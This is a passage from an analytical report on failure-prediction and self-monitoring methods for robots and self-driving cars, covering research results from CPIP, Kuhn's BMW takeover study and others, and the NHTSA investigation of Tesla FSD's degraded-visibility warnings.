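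On the same corn-field data, ROAR averaged 0.800 over five training runs, compared with 0.790 for PAAD. That difference is smaller than the gap between this PAAD score and the 0.828 that the 2022 paper reported for PAAD. For fully covered sensors, the evidence is limited to individual examples, with no count of false alarms avoided. The benefit was clearer when ROAR used only a camera. It scored 0.758, compared with 0.568 for Kahn and colleagues' type of network, which also uses only a camera. This matters for cheap robots, which may not carry a lidar.

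### A map with a probability of failure on every path

PAAD can stop a robot just before it fails, but by then the robot has already driven to the place where it would fail. *Competence-Aware Path Planning via Introspective Perception* (Rabiee, Basich and colleagues, 2022) describes a system, CPIP, that uses failure predictions to plan the whole route. CPIP represents a building as places joined by edges, such as corridors or paths across rooms. Each edge has an expected travel time and a probability for each class of failure.

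CPIP divides failures into two classes. A catastrophic failure, such as a collision, ends the task even if a person helps. After a non-catastrophic failure, such as stopping in front of an obstacle that isn't there, the robot can continue once a person intervenes. Each class has its own recovery cost, and the planner searches for the route with the lowest expected cost.

Suppose a corridor takes 60 seconds, a detour takes 80, and getting stuck in the corridor adds 300. With a 5% chance of getting stuck, the corridor takes 60 + 0.05 × 300 = 75 seconds on average, so the robot should take it. With a 10% chance, the corridor takes 90 seconds on average, so the detour is better. The two routes take the same time on average when the chance is about 6.7%.

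The probabilities come from two learned stages. First, a network similar to iVOA finds the patches of the camera image where the stereo depth is likely to be wrong. Two more networks then estimate whether those errors will make the robot fail. One receives the image with everything except the suspect patches blanked out, and the other receives the patches one at a time. CPIP accepts a prediction only if both networks agree on it.

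CPIP's first stage learned from depth errors that a depth camera labelled automatically, and the second from navigation failures that a person had signalled. Rabiee and colleagues also trained a single network to predict navigation failures directly from the raw image. This network did about as well as CPIP in the simulated town where both had been trained, but much worse in a new one. This result supports the idea from the iVOA work that a predictor can learn about rare failures from common errors.

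### Three readings of 5%

CPIP starts with a low probability of failure for every edge and updates it each time the robot drives along the edge. The update uses odds, meaning the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it isn't. If p is the new reading from the camera and p₀ is the starting probability, then

log odds(new belief) = log odds(old belief) + log odds(p) − log odds(p₀).

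Suppose the starting probability for the corridor is 1%, or odds of 1 to 99. On each of three trips, the camera gives a 5% chance of failure, or odds of 5 to 95. After the first trip, the old belief and the starting probability cancel out, so the belief becomes 5%. The second reading raises it to 21.5% and the third to about 59%.

Three readings of 5% add up to 59%, even though each on its own means that the corridor is probably safe, because 5% is high for a corridor that started at 1%. Each 5% reading multiplies the odds by 5.2. Every reading already includes the starting probability, so CPIP subtracts the log odds of p₀ to avoid counting it more than once. A reading of 1% would leave the belief unchanged. In the example above, the robot would still choose the corridor after the first trip and take the detour after the second.

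The calculation assumes that the readings are independent evidence about the corridor. If the second and third images were copies of the first, they would add no information, and the belief should stay at 5%. CPIP reduces this problem by averaging its predictions over successive frames and updating the belief once per trip, not once per image. But three trips past the same shiny floor under the same lights still produce nearly the same images. If a harmless carpet pattern causes a wrong prediction, it will probably do so on every trip, and each trip will move CPIP's belief further in the wrong direction.

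The rule also assumes that an edge either always causes failures or never does. Suppose the robot gets stuck in a corridor on 30% of its trips, and the predictor correctly gives 30% every time. Starting from 1%, the belief rises to about 95% after two readings and 99.9% after three. The planner then uses that number as the chance of failing on the next trip, although the true chance is still 30%. The assumption fits a glass wall that confuses the cameras every time better than a hazard that comes and goes.

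A false alarm may also be hard to undo. CPIP uses a camera reading only when the probability of some failure exceeds a small threshold, and the paper uses the same symbol, ε, for this threshold and the starting probability. If the two values are equal, suspicious images raise the estimated probability of failure and safe-looking ones leave it unchanged. A robot that starts avoiding a harmless corridor also stops collecting evidence about it.

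The same formula treats an actual failure as a reading with a fixed high value. If that value were 90%, a single failure would raise the belief from 1% to 90%.

### CPIP on a real robot

Rabiee and colleagues compared CPIP with two other planners, one that ignored the risk of failure and one that counted how often the robot had failed on each edge and avoided those where it failed often. They tested all three in a simulated town and on a Clearpath Husky, a wheeled robot larger than the Jackal. The Husky drove in a 60-square-metre maze and then across an entire floor of a building, where it covered more than 1.5 km. None of these places was in the training data.

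The failure counts in the table are calculated from the published numbers of avoided failures, assuming that the percentage printed beside each number is a share of the plain planner's failures.

| Trial | Tasks | Failures, plain planner | Failures, counting planner | Failures, CPIP | Tasks completed, counting planner | Tasks completed, CPIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 11 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 8 | 11 |
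| Building floor | 20 | 9 | 4 | 0 | 16 | 20 |
| Simulation | 100 | 78 | 17 | 3 | 83 | 97 |

In simulation, CPIP had 3 failures and the counting planner had 17, a reduction of 82%. This matches the paper's claim of more than 80% fewer failures than planners without introspective perception. On the real robot, CPIP completed all 31 tasks without a failure. With so few tasks, the true failure rate could still be as high as about one task in ten.

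The counting planner learns to avoid a place only after failing there, so a short trial in a new building favors CPIP. Over months in the same building, the counting planner would learn where it tends to fail, and its disadvantage should shrink. CPIP therefore helps most in the first hours or days, when a robot is also most likely to behave unexpectedly.

The number of failures avoided probably overstates how many different hazards CPIP recognised. The plain planner learns nothing, so it can fail at the same obstacle repeatedly. Once CPIP has marked an edge as dangerous, it avoids all the later failures there. This would explain how CPIP avoided 75 of 78 failures in simulation but correctly predicted only a little over 70% of failures of each class in a separate test. In that test, the simulated car drove along every edge 50 times. Most of CPIP's mistakes involved causes of failure that looked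 very different from those in the training data.

A robot can avoid failures by taking long detours, so Rabiee and colleagues compared CPIP's travel times with those of a planner that knew the true probability of failure on every edge. CPIP took 4% longer in the maze, 2% less time on the building floor and the same time in simulation. These figures include only tasks that both CPIP and the counting planner completed. False alarms therefore seem to have added little travel time. The counting planner took 22% longer in the maze, where trips were short and each delay made up a larger share of the total.

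These trials are the strongest evidence here that warnings can help a ground robot, because the planner acted on the warnings and this reduced the robot's failures. The trials took place indoors, among obstacles that included blank and reflective surfaces, which stereo cameras handle badly. The plain planner had 17 failures in 31 tasks, far too many for a working delivery robot. It is still unknown how much CPIP would help a robot that rarely fails.

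### DARPA's program on machine competence

IV-SLAM and CPIP both received funding from DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, through its Competency-Aware Machine Learning (CAML) program. DARPA announced the program in *Building Trusted Human-Machine Partnerships* (31 January 2019), with the aim of building learning systems that continuously assess their own performance and report it to the people working with them.

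Jiangying Zhou, the program manager, gave the example of a passenger choosing between two self-driving cars on a rainy night. One car can tell people from objects in such conditions with 90% accuracy, based on more than 1,000 attempts. The other has 99% accuracy, but from fewer than 100 attempts. If each attempt is a fair trial, the second car is clearly the better choice, because even 99 attempts are enough to put its accuracy above about 94%. The passenger would also need to know whether those attempts were made on similar nights.

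Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Four U.S. technology companies take on self-aware artificial intelligence (AI)* lists $20.9 million in contracts awarded in September and October 2019.

| Contractor | Contract |
|---|---|
| Raytheon BBN | $6.0 million |
| Teledyne Scientific & Imaging | $5.4 million |
| BAE Systems | $4.9 million |
| SRI International | $4.7 million |

The plan was for three years of research and one year of demonstrations, including some on military platforms.

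The work at the University of Texas at Austin was done under another contract. UT Austin's *New DARPA Project on Competency-Aware Machine Learning* describes a project on how robots can build competency models of their perception algorithms. The IV-SLAM paper gives the same contract number as Charles River Analytics' *Scientists Teach Artificial Intelligence Agents to Know Their Own Strengths*, which describes a CAML project on robot navigation called ALPACA. The company first trained software agents in a simple grid world, where they learned to keep well clear of obstacles on slippery ground and to take the shortest path on normal ground. It then moved to AirSim, the driving simulator that Rabiee and Biswas also used, and planned to transfer a successful agent to a Jackal robot on a campus, but its account ends before that step.

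DARPA's program page, *CAML*, lists the program as complete but gives no results. The Husky trials are therefore the most direct published evidence from this group of projects that a robot's estimate of its own competence can improve its navigation. They test only part of what DARPA wanted, because CPIP passes its estimates to a route planner, and no person had to understand them or decide whether to trust the robot.

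BAE Systems worked more directly on reports for people in MindfuL, a project with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The project's leader describes it in her doctoral thesis, *Towards Trust and Transparency in Deep Learning Systems through Behavior Introspection* (Allen, 2021). MindfuL monitors a neural network that recognises obstacles in images, and predicts how well the network will perform under current conditions. It groups similar patterns of activation inside the network into "strategies". Allen used images of simulated surroundings, including a landscape with lava that the software automatically labelled "volcano".

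*Measuring Competency of Machine Learning Systems and Enforcing Reliability* (2022) applies the same idea to estimating the distance to obstacles. Suppose that in training the network used strategy 1 in the dark and strategy 8 only in sunshine. If it later uses strategy 8 in the dark, it is probably processing the image inappropriately, and the mismatch can serve as a warning even when nobody knows the true distance. Like the monitors that read a detector's activations, this method requires access to the network's internals. A mismatch is only indirect evidence of an error, because the sunshine strategy might work well in a floodlit yard at night.

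## How well did the warnings work in self-driving research?

A one-second warning can be enough for a slow farm robot to stop, but a car that asks its driver to take over needs to give much more notice. *Learn from experience* (Gurău, Rao and colleagues, 2017) cites research in which people took up to 15 seconds to resume control of an automated car and up to 40 seconds to drive it steadily. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 210 m in 15 seconds.

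Researchers have looked for earlier warnings in records of past drives, in a driving network's disagreements with human drivers, and in takeovers of test cars. They scored all these warnings on recorded drives.

### A record of how the detector did last time

Gurău and colleagues drove one route through Milton Keynes, England, eight times in six months, covering 60 km and collecting about 70,000 images. They wanted to predict where along the route the car's pedestrian detector would be reliable, so that the car could offer to drive itself there and ask a person to drive everywhere else. They tried two detectors, an older one that uses hand-designed image features and a neural network called MS-CNN.

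A lidar detector supplied the labels. A camera detection that matched the lidar's counted as a success, and a phantom or missed pedestrian counted as a failure. Suppose the car has recorded n such results at one place, of which k were successes. If every success rate was equally likely at the start, the detector's success rate θ at that place now follows the distribution

θ ~ Beta(1 + k, 1 + n − k).

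In the main results, the detector counts as failing wherever θ is 0.6 or less. Under the decision rule from the first section, the car refuses to drive when the chance of failing is above 50% if a wrong offer to drive and a wrong refusal are equally bad, or above 25% if a wrong offer is three times as bad.

For example, if the detector got 3 of 4 results right at a bus stop, the chance that θ is 0.6 or less is 34%. The car offers to drive under equal costs but refuses under unequal costs. If the detector got 6 of 8 right, the same share with more evidence, the chance falls to 23% and the car offers to drive under either set of costs. On a road with no record, the chance is 60% and the car refuses. Images in which the detector correctly finds nobody are not counted, so the car would also refuse on a quiet street where there was never anybody to detect.

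The researchers compared two ways of choosing the past results. The location version uses everything recorded nearby. The appearance version uses only past images that match the current view, such as night images when driving at night or rain images when driving in rain. Because the location version needs no live image, it can mark the difficult stretches before the trip begins. Both versions can learn quirks of a place that a general predictor might miss, such as a bike rack that the detector repeatedly detected as a pedestrian.

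The table shows the results when wrong offers and wrong refusals are weighted equally. Both are given as shares of all images. The last column is calculated from the published figures.

| Detector and version | Images with an offer to drive | Wrong offers | Wrong refusals | Share of offers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older detector, location | 6.6% | 1.4% | 51.4% | 21% |
| Older detector, appearance | 41.3% | 12.4% | 27.7% | 30% |
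| MS-CNN, location | 16.6% | 6.9% | 39.7% | 41% |
| MS-CNN, appearance | 32.7% | 14.1% | 30.7% | 43% |

The same figures imply that the older detector made at least one mistake on 43% of all images, and MS-CNN on 51%. The appearance version helped the older detector noticeably, since only 30% of that detector's offers were wrong, but it did little for MS-CNN, where 43% were wrong. If a refusal counts as a warning, the appearance version caught 71% of the images on which the older detector made a mistake, but raised false alarms on 49% of the rest.

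Gurău and colleagues conclude that both versions make fewer wrong decisions than a car that always offers or always refuses to drive. But at this threshold, the location version with the older detector was wrong on about 53% of images, while always offering to drive would have been wrong on 43%.

The lidar detector may have made some of the mistakes. MS-CNN was the stronger detector on standard tests but had more bad images here, and the researchers suspect that it found pedestrians the lidar detector had missed.

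The decisions also changed far too often for a person to follow. In one setting with MS-CNN, the car kept the same decision for an average of 1 m. At 50 km/h, control would switch about 14 times a second. The longest stretch of correct predictions was 55 m, or about four seconds at that speed. The researchers did not smooth the decisions or predict the time until a failure, leaving both to later work.

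The method suits a bus or delivery van that repeats its route. When routes vary, it has the same weakness that Rabiee and colleagues point out in planners that count failures by place. Those planners need many visits to each location and provide no information about new ones.

### When a driving network departs from the human driver

*Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (Hecker, Dai and Van Gool, 2018) compared an end-to-end driving model as a whole with a human driver. Such a model goes straight from camera images to steering and speed, so it has no intermediate output that a lidar can check, such as the boxes a pedestrian detector produces.

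The researchers split about 150,000 short sequences recorded by a car in Switzerland into three equal parts. On the first part, they trained a network to predict the driver's speed and steering-wheel angle. They ran that network on the second part, labelled the moments when its predictions differed too much from what the driver did, and trained a failure predictor on those labels. They tested both networks on the third part. The failure predictor reads the last four camera frames, speeds and steering angles, and estimates whether the first network will make such an error at any time in the next two seconds.

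The researchers tried three definitions of "too far". The strictest was a difference of 2 km/h or 5 degrees at the steering wheel, and the loosest was 5 km/h or 10 degrees. They then ranked the test scenes by predicted risk, gave the riskiest ones to an imaginary human driver, and counted the failures that remained. For comparison, they gave the human the same amount of driving at regular intervals.

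They report the result as a "safety gain" of up to 349.9% over regular intervals, without giving a formula. It can't refer to the number of failures avoided. At the 40% of human driving where they report that gain, regular intervals should avoid about 40% of failures, and a method that avoided four and a half times as many would avoid 180%. The figures do make sense as a ratio of the failures that remain. On that reading, the predictor avoided these shares of all failures:

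| Share of driving done by the human | Regular intervals | Predictor, strictest definition | Predictor, middle definition | Predictor, loosest definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 16% | 27% | 41% |
| 25% | 25% | 37% | 54% | 70% |
| 40% | 40% | 56% | 72% | 87% |

Under the loosest definition of failure, the 10% of scenes that the predictor rated riskiest were about four times as likely as the average scene to contain a failure. The predictor also did better than ranking scenes by the driving network's own uncertainty, measured with dropout. Hecker and colleagues give neither a false-alarm rate nor the overall share of scenes with failures, so the share of correct warnings is unknown. If 5% of scenes contained a failure, about one in five warnings for the riskiest 10% would be correct.

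The researchers suggest that noise in the recorded steering and speed explains the weaker results under the strictest definition. The limit on how much driving is handed over may also contribute. If half of all scenes count as failures, handing over 10% of the driving can avoid at most a fifth of the failures, even with a perfect predictor.

It is also doubtful whether driving differently from the human driver should count as a failure. Driving 5 km/h slower is often harmless. The network isn't given the driver's intended route, so at a junction it may steer straight on while the driver turns right. The researchers found many of the network's failures at intersections and acknowledge that the missing route information is largely responsible. A predictor could therefore score well by recognising junctions, and a car with a route planner wouldn't need many of its warnings.

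The recordings also make the driving network's job easier. At every step, the network receives the speed and steering angle that the human chose a moment earlier. If it were driving, it would receive the results of its own choices, and a small error could put the car somewhere no human had driven it. The test can't show whether the predictor would warn of such failures. Even for the failures the test covers, two seconds is much less time than a distracted driver may need.

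### Takeovers of BMW test cars

The best-known claim in this field comes from the Technical University of Munich (TUM) and BMW. In March 2021, TUM published a press release titled *AI recognizes potentially critical traffic situations seven seconds in advance*. NVIDIA wrote on its developer site that their model had been "tested on public roads" and had predicted such situations with over 85% accuracy.

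*Introspective Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (Kuhn, Hofbauer and colleagues, 2020) reports predicting failures seven seconds ahead with more than 85% accuracy and a false-alarm rate of 20%, using data from 14 hours of automated driving. NVIDIA's description of the result leaves out the false-alarm rate.

Kuhn's doctoral thesis, *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Systems* (2022), describes the group's data, which came from BMW development cars that drove in and around Munich for six months with safety drivers, in all kinds of weather. Kuhn took the ten seconds before each of 2,549 takeovers and the same number of randomly chosen ten-second clips of normal driving, for a total of just over 14 hours. The test set has the same even split, with 255 clips of each kind.

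The safety driver started some of the takeovers, and the car's own safety system started others by returning control when it detected a problem. Kuhn treats both as failures. Manual takeovers are more valuable examples because the car would otherwise have kept driving. A correct warning before an automatic takeover mainly gives the driver more notice of a problem the car would have detected anyway.

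The group tried three kinds of input, in each case looking at the last three seconds:

- The car's motion, described by its speed, steering angle, turning rate, and forward and sideways acceleration.
- Camera images. The program subtracts greyscale images taken one second apart, which removes most of the unchanging scene and makes moving cars and pedestrians stand out.
- The paths that the car planned to follow over the next three seconds. Kuhn, Hofbauer and colleagues (2021), in *Trajectory-Based Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, proposed these as a source of information about the future.

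A self-driving car's planned paths can show a problem before its motion changes. In one recording, the car planned a lane change to the left but stayed in its lane. Each new plan needed a sharper turn, until the car planned to stop and the safety driver took over. Predictions based on the planned paths were more accurate than those based on the car's motion until about three seconds before a takeover, when the motion became slightly more informative.

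| Input | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Car's motion | 78.8% |
| Planned paths | 79.6% |
| Camera images | 85.1% |
| All three combined | 89.1% |

These averages cover the last seven seconds of each clip. Seven seconds before the end, the combined version caught over 86% of coming takeovers with a false-alarm rate below 15%, a better result than in the publicized paper. With 255 takeover clips, the margin of error on the 86% is about four percentage points.

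Kuhn also rebuilt two earlier methods and tested them on the BMW images. One, by Fridman and colleagues, compares the car's steering with that of a second network and treats disagreement as a warning. Fridman's team had reported 90% accuracy five seconds before drivers took over from a Tesla, but the method reached only 56.6% on the BMW data, where guessing would give 50%. The other method measures how much the outputs of several steering networks differ, and it reached 63.1%. Neither method learns from recorded failures, so the comparison mostly shows how useful such recordings are. The drop from 90% also suggests that accuracy measured on one manufacturer's car and one set of roads may not carry over to others.

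### How an equal mix flatters a warning

In Kuhn's test set, half of the clips precede a takeover. The predictor has a recall of 86% and a false-alarm rate of 15%, so about 85% of its warnings on this set are correct. If only one moment in a thousand preceded a takeover, as in the earlier example of the 10,000 windows, only 0.6% of its warnings would be correct, with about 174 false alarms for every correct warning.

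At a false-alarm rate of 15%, the warning would be on for about nine minutes of every uneventful hour. A supervisor already watching the road might tolerate a small light coming on that often, but a driver told it is safe to look away probably wouldn't.

As in that example, the false-alarm rate would have to fall below 0.1% for half of the warnings to be correct, and 255 normal clips are too few to show whether a predictor has reached that rate. The group could have measured false alarms on the months of recorded normal driving from which it drew the clips.

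The equal mix also affects the scores, because half of the situations in it end in a takeover. If a predictor is well calibrated on that mix, a score of 0.9 means that the evidence is nine times as likely before a takeover as at other times. When only one moment in a thousand precedes a takeover, the odds become 9 × 1/999, and the actual probability is about 0.9%. Using the raw score in the cost rule would make the car react far too often. The score is easy to correct once the true takeover rate is known.

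Choosing the normal clips at random probably also made them too easy to classify. Most driving is uneventful, while takeovers tend to happen at low speed and in complicated traffic. The predictor that used the car's motion seems to have learned this pattern. In the normal clips it got wrong, the car was going only about half as fast as in those it got right, and many of the predictor's mistakes came during left turns. Part of its accuracy may therefore come from telling a busy junction from an open road, but a driver needs to know which busy junctions the car will fail at. A harder test would pair each takeover with a normal clip from the same junction at a similar speed.

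Kuhn also does not describe keeping whole roads or drives out of the training data. Rabiee and Biswas did this with whole drives for iVOA. If the same junction appears in both the training and the test clips, some of the predictor's accuracy could come from memorizing that junction. The predictor would still be useful in Munich, but it might be less accurate in another city.

### What a recorded drive can't test

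The BMW cars drove on public roads, but the failure predictor only processed the recordings afterwards, so no safety driver received its warnings. The Milton Keynes and Swiss results have the same limitation. Recordings can show whether a warning would have come before the takeover, but not whether the driver would have reacted in time, ignored the warning after too many false alarms, or braked suddenly and caused a different accident.

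Testing on recordings is fairer when the warning changes only how the software interprets an image, because researchers can still compare the new interpretation with the correct one. In another part of his thesis, Kuhn trained a failure predictor for each sensor and gave less weight to any sensor that was likely to cause errors. This improved an object detector's performance by 4.6%. Like IV-SLAM, the system used its predictions continuously and didn't need a driver to respond.

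Kuhn also reviews a study by Michelmore and colleagues, who used dropout to measure the uncertainty of an end-to-end steering network in a simulator. High uncertainty warned of 73% of crashes three seconds ahead. These crashes were real task failures within the simulation, unlike the small departures from a human driver in the Swiss recordings. But when Kuhn adapted the idea to BMW's road data, its warnings seven seconds before a takeover were no better than guesses. The two results aren't directly comparable, because Kuhn used five separate networks instead of dropout and the steering networks weren't driving the cars. Still, they show that success in a simulator is weak evidence for success on the road.

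The 2026 voting system of Aslam and colleagues is closer to a live test, since it runs in the car, where a warning can trigger an emergency stop, an alert to a remote operator or a switch to simpler perception software. The car also saves the sensor data for later training. The researchers report validating the monitors in extensive vehicle tests.

An end-to-end driving model may not produce the object lists that this system compares, in which case it would need a different kind of monitor. Kuhn's method, which uses takeovers and planned paths, is better suited to such a model because it needs no access to the network's internals. The accuracy figures from the Swiss study and the simulator study may not hold for newer and larger driving models, since both studies used small networks and date from before 2023.

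## What happened when a camera-visibility warning was used in millions of cars?

A warning of this kind is already in use on public roads, in cars with Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD. FSD drives the car while a person watches the road. It relies on cameras alone to find vehicles, pedestrians and the road itself, so low sun, fog or dust can leave it with almost no usable information. A separate "degradation detection" system is meant to detect this and warn the driver. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), is investigating whether it does.

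Little is public about how the system works. The best clue is NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July. NHTSA asks for the classification thresholds and the sizes of the training and test sets for two components, the "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and the "Vision Failsafe Ranker", which suggests that both are trained classifiers. It also asks how many of the examples show fog, glare or airborne dust. If Tesla labels its images by such conditions, the classifiers learn to recognise poor visibility, whereas most of the failure predictors described so far learned from the mistakes of a particular program. A visibility classifier could flag a foggy road that FSD handles well and miss a clear image that FSD misreads. The case is therefore a test of warning drivers when the cameras are impaired, and it provides little evidence about any published method.

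### From four crashes to nine

Tesla's cars used to combine cameras with radar. Tesla began switching to cameras alone in mid-2021, when it also developed the degradation detection system and sent it to new and existing cars as a software update.

In October 2024, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation after Tesla reported four crashes in which a car using FSD had entered sun glare, fog or airborne dust. In one, a Model Y killed a pedestrian in Rimrock, Arizona, in November 2023, according to Tom's Guide's *Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving' mode now under federal investigation after fatal crash*. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024) mainly asked whether FSD could detect and respond to hazards in poor visibility. By March 2026, the agency had defined the suspected defect as a failure to detect degraded visibility and warn the driver.

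On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, numbered EA26002. Electrek (2026) calls this the last step before the agency closes a case or seeks a recall. The opening document, NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles and nine crashes, in which one person died and one was injured. NHTSA learned of seven crashes from mandatory company reports or the media, and of the other two from Tesla during the inquiry. It learned of none from owners' complaints (NHTSA, *Opening Resume ODI Report Identification Numbers*, 2026). NHTSA is also examining six more recent incidents that may be related.

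In the crashes it had reviewed, NHTSA found that the warning system missed common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes in similar surroundings, where the system again either detected nothing or alerted the driver too late to react. In each of those, FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it, so the warning system failed while the car was making the kind of perception error it was meant to warn about. NHTSA has not published how many seconds of warning the drivers had.

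Tesla began developing an update to the system on 28 June 2024, the day after it submitted its report on the fatal crash and seven months after the crash. NHTSA records this sequence but does not claim that the report prompted the update. According to Tesla's analysis, the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it at the time.

That is a weaker claim than preventing three crashes, because a slightly earlier alert might still have been too late. The nine crashes are also a poor test of the update, since Tesla started work on it after at least one of them and could have designed it with that crash in mind. Even by Tesla's estimate, the update would not have affected the other six. In March 2026, NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

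### A yellow alert without a chime

One of the 24 questions in NHTSA's July letter is about the "FSD Degraded" alert, which Tesla changed from red to yellow in 2024, when it also removed the chime. NHTSA asks why Tesla made these changes and whether it studied their effect on safety and on drivers' ability to recognise that they needed to intervene.

Tesla's reason isn't public. One possible explanation is false alarms, which annoy a driver less when the message is quiet and yellow than when it is red and comes with a chime. Less annoyance lowers F, the cost of a false alarm in the first section's cost rule, which makes it reasonable to warn more often. But a silent message is also less likely to work when the warning is correct, because only a driver who looks at the screen will see it. NHTSA separately asks how Tesla has reduced false detections of poor visibility and the needless braking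 they cause since April 2023, and whether those changes led the system to miss more real cases.

NHTSA also asks how long the system takes to recognise an obscured view, to decide whether FSD should stay engaged, to alert the driver and to hand over control. Suppose a car travelling at 100 km/h drives into glare that hides a stopped vehicle 150 m ahead. It will reach that vehicle in 5.4 seconds. If the software takes three seconds to recognise the glare and another second to show an alert, the driver has 1.4 seconds left, far less than a distracted person may need to take over. In this example, recognising the glare sooner could save up to three seconds, while showing the alert faster could save at most one.

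Several of the questions ask for the measurements that are missing from the public record:

| What NHTSA asked for | What the answer could show | Due in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly mileage in each driving mode since July 2024 | How far FSD drives between crashes | 12 August |
| Reasons for the new colour and the missing chime | Whether Tesla tested the effect on drivers | 12 August |
| Counts of correct and incorrect classifications for both failsafes | Recall, precision and false-alarm rate on Tesla's data | 12 August |
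| Alerts before each crash, and the time from the last alert to the crash | Lead time | 23 September |
| Expected and actual change in crash rate after each update | An estimate of the crashes prevented | 23 September |
| Changes made to reduce false alarms, and any trade-offs | Whether fewer false alarms meant more missed warnings | 23 September |

All the answers were originally due on 12 August. Tesla asked for six more weeks on eight questions, saying it needed time to locate and compile the material, and NHTSA agreed (*Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01*, 2026).

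As of late November 2026, no public copy of Tesla's answers has come to light, nor has any recall or document closing the case. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*, written after a crash in mid-October, lists the March upgrade as the latest step in this investigation. The answers may stay private, because companies can ask NHTSA to treat material as confidential business information. Tesla requested this for its entire response in a 2021 investigation of Autopilot, its older driver-assistance system, InsideEVs reported.

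### Tesla's case for cameras and an attentive driver

Tesla has long held that the driver is responsible. When the investigation opened, ABC News' *US to probe Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving' system after pedestrian killed* noted that the company had repeatedly said the system could not drive itself. Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation, acknowledged in a 2025 email to Tesla that its manuals require drivers to keep their hands on the wheel and stay attentive whenever they use FSD. A driver who follows those instructions will usually see the glare or fog without an alert. On this view, the warning is extra protection, and a crash after a missed warning is also a failure of supervision.

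The argument is weaker for errors inside the software. A driver can see fog but not whether FSD has detected the car ahead. NHTSA also says the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that FSD had reached its limits, or that they were responsible for intervening. It questioned Tesla on 15 public statements that might encourage such misunderstandings. In one, Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, replied to a post about FSD's trouble with fog, rain and direct sunlight by writing that it "can operate in all conditions".

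Musk has also given technical reasons for dropping radar, quoted in Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*. He said that Tesla's vision software had become so good that radar lowered the signal-to-noise ratio, and that people drive with eyes and a brain. The first reason has some merit, because a second sensor can make perception worse if the software can't tell which sensor is wrong. But glare and dust barely affect radar, so a car with radar could detect an obstacle that its cameras had missed. Without radar, the car has to assess its cameras largely from their own images.

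NHTSA has asked for all material related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to Tesla's understanding of cameras' limits. The document's contents aren't public, and the title alone doesn't show what Tesla's engineers concluded.

Tesla also claimed in April 2025 that "direct photon-counting" eliminates the camera degradation caused by glare, according to the document in which NHTSA closed its preliminary evaluation. The name suggests that the software works from the sensor's raw light readings instead of a finished image. That could recover detail lost in image processing, but it couldn't restore detail that a saturated sensor never recorded, and the claim doesn't cover fog or dust. NHTSA has asked for the test results and a list of the cars that have the feature.

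Tesla began releasing FSD v15 to selected customers on 21 November 2026. According to Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026), Tesla claims a 25-fold improvement in the "critical intervention rate" and better speed handling in bad weather. If the claim is right, drivers should have to take over much less often, which would matter more than a better alert. But like distance per intervention, the figure doesn't measure the warnings. According to the same release notes, Tesla also made its driver-attention monitoring less strict in the faster driving modes, where drivers have the least time to react to a late warning.

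### Why crash reports can't measure recall or false alarms

Crash reports are good evidence that a warning system can fail in a particular way, but poor evidence of how often it fails, because most of what the system does never leads to a crash. Nine crashes are enough to establish that glare, fog and dust are not unusual conditions for FSD, and to give engineers specific recordings to examine.

| | Without a takeover, a crash would follow | No crash would follow |
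|---|---|---|
| Timely warning | No report if the driver takes over in time | False alarm, no report |
| Late or no warning | A report if there is a crash, but none if the driver notices the danger unaided | No report |

Suppose FSD encounters dangerous glare 1,000 times and warns the driver in time in 991 cases. The other nine end in crashes. Another system encounters dangerous glare only nine times, misses it every time, and also has nine crashes. The first system has a recall of 99.1% and the second a recall of zero, but both produce nine crash reports. The reports also don't show how often either system gave false alarms.

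Dividing nine crashes by 3.2 million vehicles doesn't give a useful estimate of the risk either. The vehicle count includes every Tesla in which FSD has ever been active in the United States, even if the owner tried it only once, on a clear day. The mileage NHTSA requested would be a better denominator, but it isn't broken down by visibility, so the distance driven in glare or fog would still be unknown.

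The count of nine may also be too low. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling had prevented it from uniformly identifying all crashes with FSD engaged, and the agency believes this could have led to under-reporting. Separately, NHTSA (2025) began auditing late crash reports from Tesla, which blamed a data-collection fault that it said it had fixed. NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025) describes numerous reports that arrived several months or more after the crashes. In a letter about Tesla's safety data, Senator Markey's office adds that Tesla's automated system receives nothing if a severe crash destroys the equipment that transmits the car's data. The most severe crashes could therefore be the most likely to be missing from the count.

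Outsiders have even less information, because the public versions of federal crash records are redacted. Hill and Parkinson (2026) raise this problem about three other deaths in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*. Without details of the weather, the software version and the alerts, a reader can't tell whether a crash had anything to do with visibility.

Some of the nine crashes might have happened even if the air had been clear. NHTSA's definition requires that visibility was poor and that FSD was engaged at some point from 15 seconds before the crash until it ended, but it doesn't require proof that poor visibility caused the crash. In such a case, the agency's finding that the system missed the conditions or warned too late would still be correct, but an earlier warning might not have helped.

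The number of crashes prevented is the hardest figure to obtain, because it depends on what would have happened without the warning. Crash rates can be compared before and after an update, but crashes of this kind are too rare for a quick answer. For example, the number might fall from nine to four over equal distances in similar weather. Even if the update did nothing, 13 crashes would split at least that favourably by chance about 13% of the time.

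The classification counts that NHTSA requested would help estimate recall and false alarms. However, a correct classification may mean only that the software recognised fog, not that FSD was about to fail. As with the BMW clips, precision would also depend on the mix of images in the test set.

Logs from ordinary driving would be more informative, if Tesla keeps enough of them. Without waiting for another crash, reviewers could check a random sample of alerts to see how often the cameras were actually impaired. They could also check a random sample of drives through glare, fog and dust to see how often the system gave an alert.

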